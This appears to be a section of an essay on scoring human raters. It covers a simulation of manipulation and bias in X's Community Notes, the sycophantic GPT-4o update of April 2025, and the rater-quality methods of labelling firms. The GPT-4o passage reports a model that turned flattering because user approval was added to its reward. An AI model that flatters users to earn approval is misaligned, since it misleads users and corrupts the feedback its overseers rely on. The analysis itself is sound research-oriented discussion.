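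Nobody knows which notes on X really are helpful, so researchers can't measure the algorithm's errors there. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates notes and raters with known properties and runs the algorithm on them. With 2,000 raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm was highly accurate and failed to publish only 1.3% of helpful notes. Errors increased when the simulated raters were more like real ones. The algorithm suppressed helpful notes more often when raters varied in leniency, and published unhelpful notes more often when notes were polarised. Raters' preference for rating notes from their own side increased both kinds of error.

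In a simulation, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they had targeted. A simulation cannot show how often this happens on X, but this one does reveal a circularity in scoring raters by the final result. If a group is large enough to get a helpful note marked "Not Helpful", its members' early ratings match that status and their rater scores go up, while an honest rater who called the note helpful loses credit.

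### User approval and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

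OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and test results.

Users were not paid for their thumbs-up ratings, so this was not an experiment on paying raters. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so the role it assigns to user ratings is its own judgement. The episode still bears on the choice of test set. If a company used the same kind of approval to measure each rater's signed effect, raters who rewarded flattery would appear to improve the model. A trial with real users would seem to confirm this, since users in this case also liked the flattering version.

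### What data-labelling firms publish

Companies that sell labelling services or software mostly describe scoring people by their answers. Appen's documentation describes hidden test questions and a confidence score that measures agreement between contributors, weighted by how well each has done on those questions. Labelbox lets customers compare a person's labels with a benchmark answer or with other people's labels. Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth estimates each worker's reliability with a method like Dawid and Skene's. These methods all rely on known answers or agreement between workers, and none depends on how a worker's labels affect a trained model.

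Labelling firms that work for the leading AI companies publish little about how they rank individual raters, so some may privately measure each rater's effect on the trained model. This would be difficult because the labelling firm knows who made each comparison but usually doesn't train the reward model, while the AI company trains the model but may not know who the raters are. The labelling firm would have to attach a lasting identifier to each rater's comparisons, and the AI company would have to send scores back. The labelling firm would then be paying its raters according to a test set it had never seen.
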